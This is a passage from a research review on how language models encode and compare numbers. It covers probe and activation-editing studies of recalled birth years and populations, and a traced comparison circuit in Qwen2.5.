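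Earlier studies looked for a number line in isolated numerals or in one kind of prompt. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the numbers stays much the same across tasks while its location changes, so a direction found in sentences about quantity may not be the one a model uses to compare numbers. Štefánik and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama 3.2 1B, where probes fitted to artificial mathematical prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, while probes fitted to ordinary sentences worked on both.

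Hu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math represents magnitude and parity (whether a number is odd or even) in nearly perpendicular directions, 88.8° apart. The model can therefore change one without much affecting the other. This is another example of how one internal state can hold both graded and categorical information.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can read a value that the model doesn't use. Zhu and colleagues could read the first number of an addition problem from the states of later words in the prompt, but replacing those states with ones from a problem that had a different number hardly changed the answer. They conclude that the model memorized the value there without using it.

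A second experiment shows that a model may also use different information from what a probe recovers at the same position. When a model has read the first three digits of 5678, a probe can recover the partial number 567. Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-7B add 5678 and 1234, but replaced the state at the digit 7 with the state from the same position in 9999. If the model had used the partial number 999, the sum would have risen by thousands. Instead, the model answered 6932, the sum of 5698 and 1234, so only the digit at that position had changed.

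Interventions on the codes give mixed results. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's states along the direction of the probe for the answer, and the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time, though any larger number counted as a success. In one case, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. Levy and Geva changed one digit of the encoded number by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example, and asked Llama 3 8B to add 0. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and a close one in about half. It evidently uses the digit code, but may also use other information.

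These interventions concern arithmetic, and a model might represent numbers differently when it compares them. In Cacioli's comparison task, the layer with the clearest logarithmic arrangement had almost no effect on Llama's answers. In Yuchi and colleagues' tests with scientific notation, a probe of the models' internal states identified the larger number far more often than the models did, so missing information can't explain most of the models' errors.

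Cacioli averaged each number's internal states over several sentences, as Hu and colleagues did for most of their analyses. Averaging makes the order easier to see, but it removes the variation that an analog account needs to explain errors. A better test would measure how far a number's position shifts from prompt to prompt, compare those shifts with the gaps between numbers, and check whether the model errs when two numbers' positions overlap.

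### Birth years and populations

AlQuabeh and colleagues also looked for a number line in the models' internal states when the numbers were recalled facts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for celebrities' birth years and for the populations of cities and countries. They then used partial least squares (PLS) on the states at the question mark, before the models had written a number, to find a direction that tracked the answers.

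For birth years, the rank correlation between position and true value was 0.84 in the 8B model but 0.03 in the 1B model. For populations, it was 0.63 in the 8B model and 0.62 in the 1B model. The 8B model therefore represented birth years in a fairly clear order, and both models represented populations in a weaker order than that.

These results provide little evidence for or against logarithmic spacing. The logarithms of 1800, 1900 and 2000 are almost evenly spaced, so it is hard to tell a logarithmic scale from a linear one using birth years. Populations cover a much wider range, but AlQuabeh and colleagues consider the order of populations in the internal states too weak for a reliable estimate of β.

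The researchers also discarded every entity for which the model gave a wrong number, so they could not test whether misplaced states were linked to errors. The prompts asked for a number, so the states may reflect preparation to write that number. A model asked which of two cities is larger might produce different states.

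## Interventions on the stored values and comparison circuits

If a model compares two people's ages using birth years stored in its internal states, changing one of those years should change its answer. Activation interventions can test this, unlike probes, and can also show how the answer changes. An exact comparison should flip the answer only when the edited year passes the other person's, while an approximate one should shift it gradually as the two years approach and pass each other.

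Suppose B was born before A, and an edit moves B's stored birth year 30 years later. The table shows how often a model should now name B as the later-born, if it compares exactly or if the difference between the two years has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 years:

| Years between B's birth and A's | Exact comparison | Noisy comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 84% |
| 25 | 100% | 60% |
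| 35 | 0% | 40% |
| 60 | 0% | 7% |

The test works only if researchers measure the gap between the years the model outputs. If they used the true years, an exact comparison of inaccurate years would produce the same gradual decline as a noisy comparison. No such curve appears to have been published for remembered facts, but researchers have shown that edits can change both the values models output and the comparisons they make.

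### Shifting a stated birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited the values that four models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B) stated for well-known people and places. For each of six attributes, such as birth year and population, they took 1,000 popular entities and recorded the model's internal state at the end of each entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares (PLS) to find directions in these states that predicted the number the model would state, correct or not.

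In Llama 2 13B, whose internal states have 5,120 components, seven directions predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. The R² was at least 0.79 for four of the other attributes, but it was only 0.43 for elevation. Across the models, two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best R².

With an R² of 0.91, the predictions would typically be off by about 30 years if the birth years in the sample had a standard deviation of 100 years. A model that compared people using only these predictions would show a distance effect, because it would put two people born 20 years apart in the right order about 68% of the time and two people born a century apart 99% of the time. But Llama outputs a specific year, so it must have more precise information than the directions capture, either elsewhere in the same state or in later layers.

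To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, Heinzerling and Inui shifted the internal states of 100 new entities along one direction at a time, by 80 different amounts. They applied each shift to five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens. This is how Llama 2 13B's answer changed for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902:

| Size of edit | Year stated after a shift along the first PLS direction | Year stated after a shift along the fifth |
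|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The stated year generally rose as the edit increased, but it stayed the same over some ranges and jumped between others. Along the first direction, it also fell at one end, from 1815 to 1619, as the edit rose from −1.0 to −0.5. Heinzerling and Inui call the representation monotonic because the rank correlation between the edit and the stated value is high, which allows for such exceptions. The average correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

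The jumps were larger for populations. Llama put the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000 without an edit, 1.3 billion after a small upward edit and 7.5 billion after a larger one. The researchers suggest that the model tends to output numbers that are common in its training data, such as the populations of China and the world. If so, the position along the direction could vary smoothly even though the model's written answers jump.

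### Changing the answer to a comparison

Heinzerling and Inui changed only the values that models stated. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the same kind of edit to comparisons such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They first asked Llama 3 8B for the birth years, death years or latitudes of 5,000 entities and dropped every entity it got wrong. They then wrote 5,000 comparison questions using the remaining entities. The table gives Llama's accuracy with the best of ten wordings for each task:

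| Attribute | Stating the value | Comparing two known values |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72.3% | 75.6% |
| Death year | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% |

Llama had given the correct value for every entity in these comparisons, so it would have made almost no mistakes if it had recalled the same values and compared them exactly. (A latitude counted as correct if the whole number of degrees matched, which could matter for very close pairs.) But it got about a quarter of the birth-year comparisons wrong.

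These questions come close to the test described earlier of whether the distance effect remains when only pairs whose values the model knows are included. But El-Shangiti and colleagues do not report accuracy by the size of the gap between values, and they say they did not analyse the errors thoroughly. Some of the errors may come from the yes-or-no format. With one wording, accuracy on birth years was exactly 50%, as it would be if Llama gave the same answer to every question and half the correct answers were "yes".

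The researchers next used partial least squares (PLS) to find directions in the model's internal state that predicted each entity's value within the comparison question. Five directions gave an R² above 0.8 for all three attributes. They then shifted only the second entity's state along the strongest PLS direction, one layer at a time, and compared the share of answers that changed with the share that changed under a shift in a random direction.

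For birth and death years, edits along the PLS direction changed clearly more answers than edits along the random one. The difference was smaller for latitude, where Llama's answers were already close to chance. El-Shangiti and colleagues show the success rates only in graphs. They repeated the birth-year experiment with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and again found more changes with the PLS direction. In all three models, edits had an effect only in roughly the first half of the layers. By the later layers, the model may already have moved the information it needs from the second name to the end of the question.

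This is evidence that comparisons depend on information along these directions, but the measure counts any changed answer, including changes the edit should not cause. If an edit moves Messi's birth to a later year, the answer to whether Cristiano was born before him should change only from "no" to "yes", but an edit that merely disrupted the model could change it either way. The researchers also did not study how the size of the edit affected the results, so they can't show whether answers flip at a threshold or shift gradually.

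A larger problem for the analog account is that the edits may act before the model has finished recalling the years. Heinzerling and Inui found that shifting the model's internal representation of a person at a similar depth changes the year the model states. The edits to comparisons could likewise make the model recall a different year for Messi and then compare the two years exactly, so a changed answer is compatible with both analog and exact comparison.

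### Attributes with overlapping directions

A random direction is also a weak control, because a random shift is unlikely to affect anything numerical. A direction for an unrelated attribute would be a stronger control, and it would probably have some effect. When Heinzerling and Inui edited one attribute, the models' output values for other attributes changed too. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation between the size of the edit and the output value was 0.65 for the target attribute and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.58.

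Some of these side effects make sense because the values are related. A person born in 1957 could not have died in 1950, so changing someone's birth year in the model should often change their death year too. But the researchers suggest that the smaller model may also use a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years, people or metres depending on the question.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, looked for overlap in how two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, represent different numerical attributes. They fitted a PLS probe to one attribute, used it to predict another, and scored the predictions by rank correlation. Rank correlation ignores units, so if all attributes shared one magnitude scale, a probe for area should predict population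 almost as well as it predicts area.

The probes generally predicted their own attributes much better than other attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average strength of the correlation was 0.82 for a probe's own attribute and 0.25 for a different one. In Qwen2.5-32B, the averages were 0.77 and 0.21. Takagi and colleagues did not find a single set of directions that represented every attribute.

Some attributes did overlap heavily. The probe for the year a person started working predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did. This may say little about a general sense of magnitude, because the two years have a rank correlation of 0.98 in a larger sample of about 8,000 people. Area and population are a better test, since their correlation is only 0.57. To separate the two in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated how well each probe predicted one attribute after accounting for the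 other:

| Probe | Its own attribute | The other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

The area probe therefore picked up a fair amount of information about population that area could not explain, while the population probe was more specific. A model that used the area direction to compare countries might sometimes mistake a large population for a large area. For instance, it could name India as larger than Australia, which has more than twice the area but far fewer people. A model that chose the country mentioned more often in text could make the same mistake, so a test would need countries that differ in population but are mentioned about equally often.

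Irrelevant numbers in the prompt can also affect recall. Takagi and colleagues put example questions and answers about other entities before the target question. They measured the correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, controlling for the true answer. This correlation rose with the number of examples in all four models and was higher in the smaller ones. With eight examples, the position of the models' internal states along the PLS directions also followed the average, but in larger models this shift affected the answer less.

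A shared magnitude scale could explain this influence, but so could sensible guessing. A model that doesn't know a town's elevation can use the examples to estimate a typical elevation, and smaller models guess more often because they know fewer facts. The researchers controlled for the true answer but not for whether the model knew it.

They also tested only recall. An irrelevant number might affect the stored values without changing the result of a comparison. For example, doubling the stored populations of two cities leaves their order unchanged. The irrelevant number could change the answer only if it affected one city's value more than the other's.

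### A small network that recalls and compares

These experiments with pretrained models show which information matters for a comparison but not how the model makes it. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) traced more of the process in a small eight-layer network with the same design as GPT-2, which they trained on artificial facts. Each of 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, and each attribute had one of 20 ordered values, assigned at random for each entity.

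The training data contained individual facts, such as an entity's age, and comparisons, such as whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. The researchers left 10% of the facts out of the comparisons, so the network learned those values without being trained to compare them. It compared them correctly only after "grokking", in which a network starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorized its training data.

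The researchers used two methods to trace how the network did this. One was the logit lens, which converts an internal state into a prediction of the next token and so shows which value the state most resembles. The other was causal tracing, in which they replaced a state with one from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. Together, these revealed the following steps:

1. In the lower layers, up to layer 5, the network retrieves the value of each entity and stores it at that entity's position. It retrieves the two values separately, since the state for the second entity does not depend on the first.
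2. Meanwhile, it prepares the possible answers for the attribute, such as "younger", "contemporary" and "older".
3. In the upper layers, it compares the two values and selects one of the answers.

This is direct evidence that a transformer can learn to recall two values and then compare them without writing out any steps. It also explains why the network could compare values it had never seen compared. Both values come from the same store of facts in the lower layers, so the upper layers can treat a new pair of entities like any other.

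The comparison step may not be a general greater-than test. Twenty values make only 400 ordered pairs, so the upper layers could have memorized the result for each. Wang and colleagues found where the comparison happens but not how the upper layers perform it. The logit lens also can't show how precise the stored values are. If researchers considered only the top prediction, a state that mostly resembles 7 but partly resembles 6 and 8 would look the same as an exact 7.

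Errors on neighbouring values would help to settle this, but the researchers do not report accuracy by gap. If the fully trained network makes almost no errors, saved copies from earlier in training would be more useful. If the network learns to separate 3 from 15 long before it separates 7 from 8, its values may be imprecise at first and sharpen with training. If it learns both at the same time, definite values are more likely. The values were single tokens with no digits, and each entity's values were random, so neither the spelling of numbers nor any built-in link between popularity and size could distort the result.

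In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues removed the held-out entities' values altogether and gave the network only comparisons between these entities and others. The network answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of held-out entities correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. It also inferred most of the missing values. For example, an entity older than everyone with the value 7 and younger than everyone with the value 9 must have the value 8.

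A network can therefore build stored values from comparisons alone. The small models that Chan and colleagues trained may have learned the order of countries by area this way.

### A comparison circuit in a pretrained model

Pretrained models may work differently from a network trained on a single artificial task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two written numbers. Their prompt ended with a phrase such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The researchers identified these steps in the model's 28 layers:

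1. By layer 13, the model represents the size of each number as a position along a direction. The position changes gradually with the number.
2. In layer 14, an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The model adds the two representations together along nearly perpendicular directions, so they form a plane on which each pair of numbers is a point.
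3. Other components in the same layer, called neurons, respond to particular regions of this plane. Some compare the numbers within a limited range, while others mainly identify the range.
4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into an almost binary signal for which number is larger.

The model then uses this signal to choose a position in the prompt rather than a value. When the researchers copied the relevant internal states from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied states carried the information that the first number was larger, but the model took the number itself from the new prompt.

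Hindupur and colleagues also moved the internal state around the plane and recorded the probability of each answer. Lines of equal probability ran roughly parallel to the boundary between pairs where the first number was larger and pairs where the second was. The answer therefore depended mainly on the distance from that boundary. When they held 12 neurons in layers 14 and 15 at their original outputs, these edits had much less effect.

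The circuit has features of both accounts. Its inputs vary continuously with the numbers, as in an analog code, but its output is almost a yes-or-no answer, as in an exact test. Whether it produces a distance effect depends on how well the neurons separate points near the boundary. The experiment can't show this because the two numbers always differed by at least 10, which excluded pairs such as 47 and 48, where the accounts would differ most.

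The researchers say they have shown that changing these states is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them to compare numbers. They also tested only one model on one task. In Cacioli's experiments with mixed formats, shifting Llama's states along a magnitude direction changed its answer probabilities by only a few percentage points. Sasaki and colleagues found that Qwen3 compared numerals and units as separate parts.

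No one appears to have published a study this detailed on remembered values in a pretrained model. Chan and colleagues studied only the models' answers and left the internal mechanisms to future work. A model may recall the areas of two countries and pass them to a circuit like Qwen's, but nobody has shown this.

### When a graded value is also a recalled value

The circuits make the contrast between the two accounts less clear, because a model could recall Popper's birth year and store it as a position along a direction. That position would be both a recalled value and an analog magnitude, and its precision would determine how the model behaved. If each position had an error of one year, the model would correctly order two people born five years apart 99.98% of the time, which would look like an exact comparison. With an error of 10 years, it would be right 64% of the time.

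The accounts still differ on whether the model computes a definite year before comparing. The plateaus that Heinzerling and Inui found could help test this. Along the first PLS direction, small upward edits left Popper's stated birth year at 1902, and a slightly larger edit changed it to 1929. Researchers could apply the same edits while asking the model whether Popper was born before someone born in 1910. If the model compares definite years, its answer should stay the same along the plateau, then flip when the year jumps. If it compares positions along the direction, its preference for "yes" should weaken before the stated year changes.

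Researchers would also need to record the probabilities of other years, not just the year the model states. An edit might raise the probability of 1929 from 5% to 40% while leaving 1902 the most likely answer. A model that recalled one of these years and compared it exactly would then become less certain that Popper was born before 1910. An analog comparison would be the better explanation only if the model's preference changed by more than these probabilities predict.
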